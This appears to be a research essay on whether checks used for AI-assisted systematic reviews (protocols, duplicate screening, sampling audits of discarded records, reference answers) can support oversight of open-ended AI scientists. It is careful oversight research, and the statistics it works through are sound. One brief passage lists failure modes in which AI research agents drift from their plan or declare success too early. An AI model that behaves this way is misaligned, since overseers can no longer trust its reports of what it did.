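# Limits of generalizing from systematic reviews to open-ended research by AI

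## What is a systematic review, and what is open-ended research by AI?

If people can oversee an AI system that writes a systematic review, does that show that they can oversee an AI scientist? A systematic review is a study that gathers and combines all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Drug regulators, insurers and doctors rely on such reviews, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work of producing them. An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, from idea to written result, with little human direction. Its written results look like scientific papers, as systematic reviews do. But people have had more than thirty years to work out how to check systematic reviews, compared with only about two for papers by AI scientists built on language models.

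If the checks that work on systematic reviews also work on AI research in general, they solve much of the problem of supervising AI scientists. But they may work on reviews only because a review has a fixed question, a finite set of documents and accepted answers to compare with. In that case, success on reviews is much weaker evidence that the checks will work on AI scientists. Judging which is true requires knowing what reviewers and AI scientists do.

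### One medical question, from protocol to answer

Cochrane (2024), an international network that prepares reviews of health care, publishes a handbook whose core chapters roughly follow the steps of a review. This section uses one question that Cochrane has reviewed as an example: when a baby born at or near full term needs help to start breathing, should staff use normal air or extra oxygen?

A review team that follows the handbook begins by splitting the question into population (these babies), intervention (air), comparison (extra oxygen) and outcomes (death before leaving hospital, brain injury, later development), a scheme called PICO. *Defining the criteria for including studies* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the population, intervention and comparison usually translate directly into eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies count. The team also specifies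 a type of study, most often the randomised trial. Outcomes are not normally used as criteria. A trial of air against oxygen belongs in the review even if it reported no usable figures on deaths, because excluding it would let selective reporting bias the evidence.

Before the work starts, the team writes a protocol that sets the review's question, search, eligibility criteria and analysis. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, explain that reviewers often already know some of the studies, which can influence how they define the question or which comparisons they choose. So the protocol also commits them to a way of judging study quality, a statistical method, a small number of subgroups and the outcomes for the final summary table. Cochrane publishes its protocols, and teams can register theirs on PROSPERO, a public register of reviews, so readers can compare the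 plan with the finished review. The team may still change the plan when something unforeseen comes up, provided that it declares the change and does not choose it for its effect on the result. However, Cochrane cites a survey of 300 reviews indexed in November 2020 in which fewer than half gave any information on a protocol or registration.

The searchers build their search terms from the eligibility criteria in the protocol. Cochrane requires them to search at least MEDLINE and Embase, two large medical databases, and CENTRAL, its own register of trials, though a team without access to Embase is exempt from searching it. They may also look for unpublished trials, because a trial's results can affect whether a journal publishes it. *Search strategy development*, by Arber, Wood and Miller, describes the aim as finding as many of the relevant studies as possible. Such a search also returns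 a lot of irrelevant material. The result is a closed corpus, the finite list of records from which the screeners will choose the studies. Each record is typically a title and an abstract.

Screening takes up much of the labour. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, two or three researchers typically read tens of thousands of titles and abstracts. They discard those that clearly don't fit, then read the remaining papers in full and check them against the criteria. They merge multiple reports of the same trial into one study and record at least one reason for each exclusion that a reader might question. Screening produces a list of included studies.

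Data extraction turns that list into a table. For each trial, the reviewers record the data the protocol calls for, here the number of babies in each group and how many of them died or suffered brain injury. They then assess the risk of bias, meaning how far a study's design or reporting could have distorted its result. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists what reviewers check with Cochrane's widely used tool: whether treatments were assigned at random, whether the people assessing outcomes knew who got which treatment, whether outcome data are missing, and whether the investigators reported everything they had planned to report. Two reviewers rate each item separately and record their reasons. The statisticians then receive each trial's numbers with a rating of how far to trust them.

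Meta-analysis combines the numbers into one estimate. Cochrane lets authors use any method for this, and a common one weights each trial by its precision:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ), with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect that trial i found, and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how much that finding could vary by chance. A trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. This simple version assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect, while "random-effects" versions allow the true effect to differ from trial to trial.

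In the last stage, reviewers use the pooled estimate and the bias ratings to rate their certainty in the evidence. They follow a scheme called GRADE, which rates the whole body of evidence on each important outcome. For the newborns, the reviewers concluded that giving air instead of extra oxygen may reduce deaths before discharge, but they could not be certain because the studies were not good enough. Air may make little or no difference to moderate or severe brain injury. The reviewers could say almost nothing about long-term effects, because no study had reported on children's development past their first birthday using accepted definitions.

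Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) say in *Introduction*, the handbook's opening chapter, that a full review often takes more than two years after the protocol is published; The New Republic gives 10 to 14 months as typical in medicine. The main attraction of AI here is saving time. Older tools only sort the records so that a human screener sees those most likely to be relevant first. Some newer tools, built on generative AI, take on the search, the selection and the summary.

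### Sensitivity, specificity and duplicate review

Two measures describe how well a person or a machine screens. Suppose a search returns 1,020 records, of which 20 are truly eligible, and a screener sorts them like this:

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| Discarded | 1 | 900 | 901 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible records that the screener kept, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener discarded, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Somebody has to read the 100 papers kept by mistake in full before rejecting them, but the one eligible record that was discarded is probably lost for good, because nobody plans to look at it again. Reviewers therefore accept modest specificity in exchange for high sensitivity. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a screener who discarded everything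 would be right on 98% of these records and have a sensitivity of zero.

In practice, a reference answer determines which studies count as "truly eligible". A reference answer is a result that people accept as correct for scoring, such as the list of studies that a published review included. The search has a sensitivity too. If 25 eligible trials exist and the search found 20, its sensitivity is 80%. If the screener then kept 19 of those 20, search and screener together caught 19 of 25, or 76%. The search's sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all 25 eligible trials, whereas anyone willing to judge all 1,020 records can work out the screener's.

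In duplicate review, two reviewers judge the same item separately and then resolve any disagreement. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* treats this as mandatory for deciding whether a study meets the criteria, but only desirable for the first pass over titles and abstracts. It also calls for teams to define in advance how they will settle disputes. If each reviewer misses one eligible record in 20, and the misses are independent, both will miss about one eligible record in 400. The misses are not independent when both reviewers misread a criterion in the same way. They will then discard the same record, and because they agree, there is no dispute to resolve.

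### What an AI scientist does

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research. An AI that screens records on its own might qualify. The number of stages does not distinguish an AI scientist from an AI that writes a whole review, since both combine several. The important difference is what stays fixed, because open-ended research is research in which the question, the method and the test of success may all change during the work.

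*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a current system in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. A person sets the area in a sentence or two (in the latest version, societal problems and open data) and approves the instructions. An AI coding agent then takes over. It first lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later and restates each as a general capability. It then looks for fields outside computer science where someone could not make a judgement because they lacked that capability, and writes at least twelve candidate questions.

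The agent then puts each candidate question through six checks, including whether the answer would simply follow from definitions and whether public data exist to verify the AI's own judgements. It discards or rewrites candidates that fail, scores the candidates from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and sends the best five to a different AI model for one critique before choosing one. It records a plan, writes and runs the code on a laptop, and drafts the paper. All the work up to and including the draft has a limit of twelve hours. A reviewing agent, built on another company's model, then reruns the study from its records and lists the problems it finds, and the research agent has two hours to respond and revise. Fujimura acknowledges that the checks and scores are the agent's own judgements and that nothing enforces them.

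In a run like this, the research question is one of the products. The agent arrives at it by proposing, discarding and rescoring candidates, and can still change it after settling on a favourite. In every one of Fujimura's evaluation runs, the critique changed the study's comparisons and measurements, which determine what would count as a positive finding. The agent alone decides which of the critic's points to adopt.

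The starting instructions also matter a good deal. During development, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science, added one sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, and made some smaller changes. The topic then changed from software caches in one run to the monitoring of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, in drinking water in the next. Fujimura calls these observations, not controlled comparisons, which seems right because several parts of the instructions changed at once.

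Results can also change the direction of the research. The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), runs its experiments as a branching search in four stages: a first investigation, tuning, the main research agenda, and tests that remove one component at a time. The best-performing version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next, and the system keeps notes on each result for later planning. Letting results change the method this way would break the central rule of a systematic review's protocol, but it is ordinary good practice in exploratory research, because scientists should usually follow up unexpected findings.

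Whether research counts as a success can depend on where it is submitted. One manuscript from The AI Scientist reported a negative result and scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine-learning workshop that had asked for interesting negative results. Another venue might have treated the same experiments as a failed project.

Some shifts are faults. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists failure modes that Trehan and colleagues drew from four attempts to produce papers autonomously, including "implementation drift under execution pressure" (roughly, the code stops matching the plan when the work gets difficult) and declaring success too early. A reader who sees only the finished paper may struggle to tell such a shift from a sensible change of direction.

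Openness comes in degrees. A table of research systems in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) sets out what people supplied to each one, and Fujimura's system fits at the open end:

| System | What people supply | What the system settles | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a robot for yeast genetics (2004–2009) | A logical model of the organism, laboratory tests, the space to search | Hypotheses and choice of experiments | Automated laboratory tests; human interpretation |
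| ScientistTwo (2026) | Problems from published papers, with datasets and metrics | Ideas, code, experiments, paper | AI reviewers; people score a subset |
| The AI Scientist (2024–2025) | A code template or a topic | Ideas, code, experiments, paper | A model reviewer; workshop reviewers |
| Fujimura's system (2026) | A broad area | Question, method, measures, paper | A critic model and reviewing models |

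ScientistTwo is closer to a systematic review than the label "AI scientist" suggests, because people give it both the problem and the metric. In Fujimura's system, no one outside the run sets a metric.

### Oversight, and why a testbed needs a score

Oversight is how people find and correct errors in an AI system's work. In a systematic review, a second screener provides oversight, and so does a reader who checks the finished review against its protocol. Scalable oversight means methods intended to keep oversight reliable when the system is more capable than its overseers or produces more than they can read. Systematic reviews already involve more material than overseers can read. AI scientists may also become more capable than their overseers, if they come to do work that few people are competent to judge.

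To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need a testbed, a task on which they can try the method and measure its success. Suppose a new checking tool helps an overseer find eight errors in an AI-written paper. The overseer's sensitivity is 80% if the paper contains ten errors, but only 20% if it contains forty. Without an independent count of the errors, researchers learn very little from the eight that were found, and they cannot tell whether the tool beats an unaided reader. They also need to count false alarms, since an overseer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence.

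A published review's list of included studies supplies such a count, at least for the selection of studies. Ding and colleagues use "testbed" more loosely, applying it to computational AI research because outsiders can inspect the code, the experiments and the write-up. Inspection helps, but someone can rerun every script and still not know whether the result is new or whether the comparison behind it was fair. Ding and colleagues also find that independent checks are most limited where the system decides what is worth studying and whether a result is real.

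The need for a score also limits which tasks people test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) argues that current evaluations either use narrow, verifiable tasks, which leave out open-ended research, or rely on blind peer review of AI-written papers, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck. Systematic reviews are verifiable tasks, which makes them attractive for measuring oversight methods but is also the reason to doubt that the measurements would hold for an AI scientist that chooses its own question.

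## What makes a systematic review easy to check?

A reader who doubts part of a systematic review can often check it without redoing the whole review. This is possible because the question is fixed, the corpus is closed, the team states its eligibility criteria in advance, outsiders can check each stage separately, and reference answers exist for comparison. Some checks take much more work than others. Comparing a review with its protocol means reading two documents, while showing that the screeners missed almost nothing can mean rereading thousands of records.

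### A fixed question

A fixed question lets a reader compare what the team planned with what it reported. The reader can check the finished review against the dated, registered protocol for changes to the population, intervention, comparison, outcomes, subgroups and statistical method. Suppose the team that compared air with oxygen for newborns had registered death before discharge as its main outcome, then published a review that led with brain injury. The reader would see the switch and could ask whether the results had prompted it.

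Such a switch can make a chance result look like a finding. If air and oxygen were equally good and the team looked at ten independent outcomes, the probability that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that chose its main outcome after seeing the results could choose that one. *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* addresses this problem by listing the changes that readers should be able to detect, which are outcomes that authors add, drop, or move between primary and secondary status.

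A difference from the protocol does not prove bias. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, a widely used reporting guideline, accepts that a team may extend its search to newer studies or broaden a criterion that proved too narrow. Readers therefore need to know when and why the team made a change. The protocol in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, for a review of AI tools that sort referral letters, commits its team to log each amendment's date, the section affected, the reason and the expected effect on the findings.

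*Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (a form of light therapy) compares 129 reviews with their registered protocols. In 29, the published version differed from the plan, mostly in small ways such as an extra database. Six differed in ways more likely to affect how people read the findings, usually through a change of outcomes. That is a fairly low rate, but it comes from one narrow field and leaves out reviews that had no registered protocol.

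The comparison also assumes that the authors wrote the protocol before they knew the results. A registration date shows when they filed the plan, but they could have read some of the studies before then.

### A closed corpus

Because the corpus is a finite list, an auditor can check the records that the screeners discarded. Suppose a search returns 20,000 records. The screeners discard 19,000 of them based on title and abstract, read the other 1,000 in full and include 100 studies. An auditor then carefully reads a random 300 of the 19,000 discarded records and finds nothing relevant. The screeners could still have missed many relevant studies.

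Let p be the share of the discarded records that are in fact relevant. The probability that 300 random records contain none of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any value of p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.01. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three: if n random draws turn up nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. One per cent of 19,000 is 190, so the screeners could have missed about 190 relevant studies while including 100. The sensitivity of the screening could be as low as 100 / (100 + 190), or about 35%.

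The figure of 190 is a worst case, not an estimate. The auditor's sample would contain no relevant records if the screeners had missed nothing, but it would also contain none about one time in twenty if they had missed 190.

How many records must the auditor read to show a sensitivity of at least 95%? With 100 studies included, five missed studies would give 100/105, or 95.2%, and six would give 94.3%. The auditor therefore has to rule out six or more. If the auditor samples n of the 19,000 records, each missed study has a probability of 1 − n/19,000 of staying out of the sample, and all six stay out with a probability of roughly

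(1 − n/19,000)⁶

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 7,470. The auditor has to read about 7,500 discarded records, nearly 40% of the pile, without finding one relevant study. (The rule of three would ask for 9,500, because it ignores how much of the pile the auditor has used up.) The reasoning is that of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, who proposed a test of this kind for deciding when a team can safely stop screening. Between the two samples, the guarantee improves slowly:

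| Discarded records sampled, none relevant | Relevant studies that could still be missing | Lowest sensitivity consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 190 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 65% |
| 3,000 | 17 | 85% |
| 7,500 | 5 | 95% |

If the sample contains one relevant study, the auditor would need a larger sample of about 9,900 records, with no second relevant study, to support the same claim. Extending a sample after seeing its contents also weakens the 95% guarantee somewhat, because the auditor gets several chances to pass. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally address this, although it made little difference in their simulations.

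The auditor can set a lower bound on sensitivity only because the size of the discarded pile is known. The clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate of missed studies is probably below 1%, and the auditor has to multiply that rate by the 19,000 discarded records to get a number of studies. If the pile held 190,000 records, the same sample would allow for up to 1,900 missed studies and a sensitivity as low as 5%.

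Checking a review takes a larger sample when relevant records are rare. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had 47 relevant records among 5,999. After the screeners had found 45 of these, 5,029 records remained unread, and the test had to rule out three or more relevant ones among them. By the formula above, that takes a sample of about 3,200 with no relevant records. In another collection, with 240 relevant records, the test had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which takes a sample of only about 700. An auditor who wants to estimate sensitivity without relying on the screeners' count needs an even larger sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) puts the requirement at a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which means 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. In the example above only 0.5% are, so the auditor would need 77,000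 records from a search that returned 20,000, and it would be easier to screen everything again.

Sampling the discarded pile also misses some errors. In the example, the screeners rejected another 900 papers after reading them in full, and a sample of the 19,000 can't reveal mistakes among those. Lawyers who search company files for evidence have run into the same problem. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, describes a June 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave. A sample of the records that the software had set aside suggested a sensitivity of 100%. When an expert judged a random sample of all the documents, without knowing how the workflow had treated them, the figure was 64%. Human reviewers had wrongly marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the first sample didn't cover those documents. The article's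 writer works for a company in this business and advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks, but the explanation is Redgrave's and it makes sense.

No sample from the corpus can show which studies the search missed. A librarian quoted by The New Republic worries that AI search tools give the impression of having searched everything when they don't have access to all the databases.

### Eligibility criteria stated in advance

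When a team writes down its criteria, two reviewers can judge the same record independently. If the criteria existed only in one reviewer's head, a disagreement might mean that the two had different ideas of relevance. With written criteria, it is more likely to mean that one of them made a mistake. According to Cochrane, having two people select studies reduces mistakes and limits the influence of one person's biases.

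The best evidence on how much the second reviewer adds comes from a randomised trial. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers. After a training exercise, each participant received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic and judged them against criteria fixed beforehand. Together they made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, so about 12 people judged each one. The researchers then compared the decisions with two published reviews:

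| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Relevant studies missed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86.6% (80.6–91.2%) | 13% | 79.2% |
| Two reviewers | 97.5% (95.1–98.8%) | 3% | 68.7% |

One reviewer would miss about 13 of 100 relevant studies, and two reviewers would miss about three. Two reviewers would also let through about 2,100 more irrelevant records in a search of 20,000, although in a real review they would discuss their disagreements and drop many of these.

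The trial randomised which topic and abstracts each person got, and the researchers calculated both rows from the same pool of decisions rather than assigning people to work alone or in pairs. So it shows the effect of pairing independent judgements, but not of two colleagues working together for months. An earlier conference report, *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020), gives slightly different preliminary totals and a breakdown by topic. Single reviewers missed 16% of the relevant studies in public health and 9% in the drug topic, where only randomised trials were eligible. This fits the idea that sharper criteria are easier to apply, though the comparison covers only two topics. Experience with literature reviews made no statistically significant difference.

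The figures also allow a rough test of whether reviewers make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both reviewers in a pair would miss 13.4% × 13.4%, or 1.8%, of relevant studies. The trial's figure is 2.5%, with an interval that easily includes 1.8%. The evidence is clearer for irrelevant records. If a record survives whenever either reviewer keeps it, independent errors would give a pair a specificity of 79.2% × 79.2%, or 63%. The trial's figure is 68.7%, with an interval that starts at 66.4%. Reviewers seem to have wrongly kept some of the same records, which suggests that certain abstracts mislead most people.

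Earlier evidence on single screening is limited. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, a 2019 review of methods, found only four usable evaluations, covering 23 single screenings. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. Missed studies don't always change the conclusion. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one evaluation in which single screening left the conclusions unchanged and another in which similar shortcuts changed them substantially in three of six cases.

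The trial's result also affects the audit of the discarded pile, because an auditor working alone would presumably overlook relevant records too. If the auditor misses 13% of those in the sample, the clean sample needed to show 95% sensitivity grows from about 7,500 to about 8,600.

Many teams report how often their two reviewers agreed, but with rare events the raw figure is close to useless. Imagine two reviewers who each keep 20 of 1,000 records, with only five in common. They agree on 970 records, or 97%, because nearly all of the records are easy rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

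κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.1%, so κ is weak, at about 0.23. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression*, a recent review, similarly reports 83–99% raw agreement on titles and abstracts but mostly slight to fair kappas. Its authors conclude that kappa understated how well they agreed. That may be partly right, but raw agreement is little evidence of how well they agreed on the few records that mattered.

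A second reviewer adds less when the criteria leave little room for judgement. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports a sensitivity of 98–100% when a single reviewer could reject records that failed several criteria or one objective criterion. A team could save a lot of labour this way and use two reviewers only for the harder decisions.

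### Separate stages

Each stage of a review starts from a recorded input and ends with a recorded output, so someone can redo one stage and leave the others alone. Cochrane requires authors to document their decisions on all the records in enough detail to complete a flow diagram, which shows how many records entered and left each stage. In the example, 20,000 records minus 19,000 leaves 1,000 papers to read in full, and the team should be able to account for the 900 that it then rejected. If its reasons cover only 880, twenty papers have gone missing. (Merging several reports of the same trial will also lower the count.)

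Checking the stages separately also shows where an error arose. Suppose one trial found an effect of −0.2 in favour of air, with a standard error of 0.1, and another found +0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled effect is (−20 + 2.5)/125, or −0.14, which favours air. If the person copying the numbers drops the first minus sign, the pooled effect becomes +0.18, which favours oxygen. A statistician who reruns the meta-analysis from the review's table will also get +0.18 and correctly conclude that the analysis is sound given that table. Someone who compares the table with the two trial reports will find the mistake in minutes.

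Researchers can also give a single stage of a review to different people and check how well they do it. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers screened records for a set of urgent reviews, and the researchers compared their decisions with the studies that the reviews included. The volunteers had wrongly rejected four of the 109 included studies. The researchers could identify all four and look for reasons. One was a small modelling study from before the pandemic.

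However, a score for one stage may not match its effect on the finished review. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, cite a test in which ChatGPT wrongly discarded 16 relevant abstracts from one software engineering review and 35 from another. After full-text screening, only two of the 16 and four of the 35 still counted as lost evidence, presumably because the reviewers had rejected the rest after reading the full papers. A stage can also look better alone than in the whole process, since no later stage can recover a study that the search never found.

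### Reference answers

An evaluator who has a list of the studies that a careful team included can give a new screener the same records, hide the team's decisions, and measure the share of the included studies that the screener finds, which is called its sensitivity. Evaluators prefer sensitivity to overall accuracy because accuracy can be high even for a useless screener when relevant records are rare.

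In the search of 20,000 records, a screener who finds 95 of the 100 relevant studies but wrongly keeps 1,900 irrelevant records is right about 90.5% of the records, compared with 99.5% for a screener who discards everything.

Choosing a screening model by accuracy can favour one that finds no relevant papers. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test of 18 language models, including one review for which the reference answers listed 172 relevant papers among about 4,500. The small model gemma:7b found none of the 172 but had an accuracy of 96.17%, while llama3.1:8b found 82 and had an accuracy of 91.80%. Neither would be acceptable in a real review. Madeyski and colleagues suggest weighting a missed study ten times as heavily as a wrongly kept record, unless the people who will use the review prefer another ratio. This gives gemma:7b a weighted error of 1,720 and llama3.1:8b one of 1,181,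 where lower is better. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because sensitivity alone would favour a screener who keeps every record, which scores 100% but saves no work.

Reference answers also let researchers test the checks themselves. Many teams use software that ranks records by likely relevance, and stop reading when the relevant ones seem to have run out. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that nobody in a live review knows the true sensitivity until every record has been screened. In a finished review the relevant records are known, so researchers can replay the screening and see what each stopping rule would have missed. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did this in 2020, the common rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row fell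 short of 95% sensitivity in 39% of runs.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods by replaying the screening of 81 sets of records. Only the statistical test from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen reliably met its target, and it tended to stop later than necessary. Repke and colleagues set out to exclude collections in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, so their result doesn't directly cover a search like the one in the example. Practice is well behind this research. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews that let software exclude records without a human reading them, and 57 did not state when or why the team stopped screening.

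The reference answers may be wrong. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* warns that its manual screening decisions probably contain errors, because screeners get tired and tend to include too many records. If the original team overlooked a relevant study, a better screener who finds it will be penalized for a false positive. A language model may also have seen the published review during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Of the 29 papers on AI screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only one reported testing its model on reviews published after the model's release.

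The five checks depend on the following conditions:

| Feature | Check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | Compare the finished review with its dated protocol | The authors wrote the protocol before they knew the results, and they declare and explain their changes |
| Closed corpus | Read a random sample of the discarded records and calculate how many relevant studies could still be missing | The auditor knows the total and recognises a relevant study; the search returned the studies that matter |
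| Eligibility criteria stated in advance | Have a second person judge the same records independently | The criteria are clear enough for two people to apply alike, and the two do not make the same mistakes |
| Separate stages | Redo one stage from its recorded input | The team kept full records, and someone has also checked the input |
| Reference answers | Count how many of the accepted studies a screener finds | The accepted list is correct and complete, and the screener has not seen it before |

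## How well do these checks work when AI does the review?

Researchers usually test an AI reviewer by giving it records that a human team has already judged and comparing the two sets of decisions. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues did this on a large scale with otto-SR, a workflow built on language models. They describe it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

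### otto-SR against human reviewers

otto-SR does the screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment for a review. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a library guide, it screens with GPT-4.1 and extracts data with o3-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. For the screening test, Cao and colleagues took 32,357 records from five published reviews and counted a record as eligible if the original team had kept it after reading the full text. For the extraction test, they took 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews, and blinded adjudicators went over the original reviewers' data to settle the correct values. Human researchers with graduate-level training did both tasks as well:

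| Task | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, in a review with 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about three and the human reviewers about 18. Otto-SR's specificity is 0.2 percentage points lower, which across some 32,000 ineligible records adds only about 65 for someone to reject.

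However, the human reviewers in the otto-SR study scored lower than those in other studies. In the Cochrane Crowd trial, pairs of volunteers reached a sensitivity of 97.5%, slightly above otto-SR's and 16 points above that of the human pairs it was compared with. The volunteers worked on different reviews and judged only abstracts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the human pairs is large. Human data extraction was also less accurate than in other studies. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) puts the usual rate of errors in human extraction at around 15% of items, most of them minor, compared with about 20% in the otto-SR study. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 63 papers in which people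 extracted data with 89% accuracy and people assisted by a language model with 91%. otto-SR may well be better than most reviewers, but the size of its lead depends a lot on which reviewers it is compared with.

Cao and colleagues have also toned down the claims in their preprint. In the June 2025 version, they wrote that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", and that otto-SR had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. A later version reports the same screening and extraction figures and adds a test of risk-of-bias assessment, but leaves out all three claims. In it, Cao and colleagues also explain that two people reviewed every discrepancy when otto-SR redid a set of Cochrane reviews, so the final results came from the AI and people together. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 still includes the two-day figure and the claim of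 "superhuman performance".

The developers have an interest in the result. The UBC guide describes otto-SR as a planned platform, led by Cao, that was unreleased as of 2026 but open to early sign-ups. Until it is released, outsiders can't run the same system on reviews they choose. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, a study of the wider field by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, concludes that published work on AI reviewers rarely reports safeguards that a reader could verify.

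### When the reference answer is incomplete

In their last test, Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on 146,276 records to redo and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews. The original authors had found 64 eligible studies, and otto-SR found 114. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which suggests that nine reviews had no wrong exclusions and three had at least one. With the new studies and the human-verified data, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A small change can move a result across that threshold, so these three cases don't show how much the medical advice would differ.

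The same decisions can score differently depending on which list of studies counts as correct. Suppose that otto-SR's 114 studies include all 64 of the original ones. If the original lists are the reference, 50 of otto-SR's inclusions are false positives and its precision (the share of the studies it kept that are eligible) is 56%. If the longer list is the reference, otto-SR's precision is 100% and the original reviews' sensitivity (the share of eligible studies they included) is 56%.

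The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the original authors, because the rerun also updated the reviews and some of the extra 50 studies may have appeared after the original searches. In the June 2025 version, Cao and colleagues counted a median of two studies per review that the original authors had likely missed, and a quarter of the reviews had more than six.

The result also weakens the evidence from the screening test in which otto-SR scored 96.7%. That test treated the original teams' decisions as correct and made no adjustment for studies those teams had overlooked. If the five reviews had gaps like those in the Cochrane reviews, the sensitivity figures leave out the missed studies, which may be harder to find than the ones the teams found.

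For the Cochrane reviews, Cao and colleagues corrected the reference answer by having two people review each discrepancy between the AI and the original team. This saves a lot of work, but nobody rechecks a record that both rejected. Suppose a corpus holds 100 eligible studies, of which the original team found 60 and the AI finds 90, so the AI's true sensitivity is 90%. If their misses are independent, they have about four misses in common (40% × 10%). The corrected list then has 96 studies, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 90/96, or 94%. If the AI misses only studies that the team also missed, perhaps because their abstracts leave out the key detail, they have ten misses in common. The corrected list then has 90 studies, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

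To detect such shared misses, someone has to audit a sample of the records that everybody rejected. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) did this for a benchmark built from their own review of AI tools for literature reviews. They labelled 2,000 records by hand, used a group of language models to discard 36,816 of the remaining 40,981, and labelled the rest by hand. They then read 500 randomly chosen discarded records and found two relevant ones.

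The reference answer probably lacks about one relevant paper in 13. Zabaleta and Lin reasonably call two in 500, or 0.4%, a low rate, but 0.4% of 36,816 is about 147 papers, and they had accepted only 1,819. The sample is also small enough to be consistent with about 460 missing papers, which would put the whole procedure's sensitivity at about 80%. Zabaleta and Lin chose this group of models because it missed nothing on their test records, but the hand-labelled set contained only 52 relevant records. A group that misses 5% of relevant records would still have about a 7% chance of finding all 52.

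### From explicit items to matters of judgement

An AI reviewer's accuracy can vary widely between the items it extracts, and an average score doesn't show this. Cinar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 each fill in a 21-field form for 536 papers on agent-based models of COVID-19, which simulate many individuals who meet and infect one another. A human team had already completed the same form over about a year, with two independent reviewers per paper and a third person to settle disagreements. On average, GPT-4.1 matched the human team's final answers on 78% of the form and GPT-5.0 on 82%, for under $10 per model.

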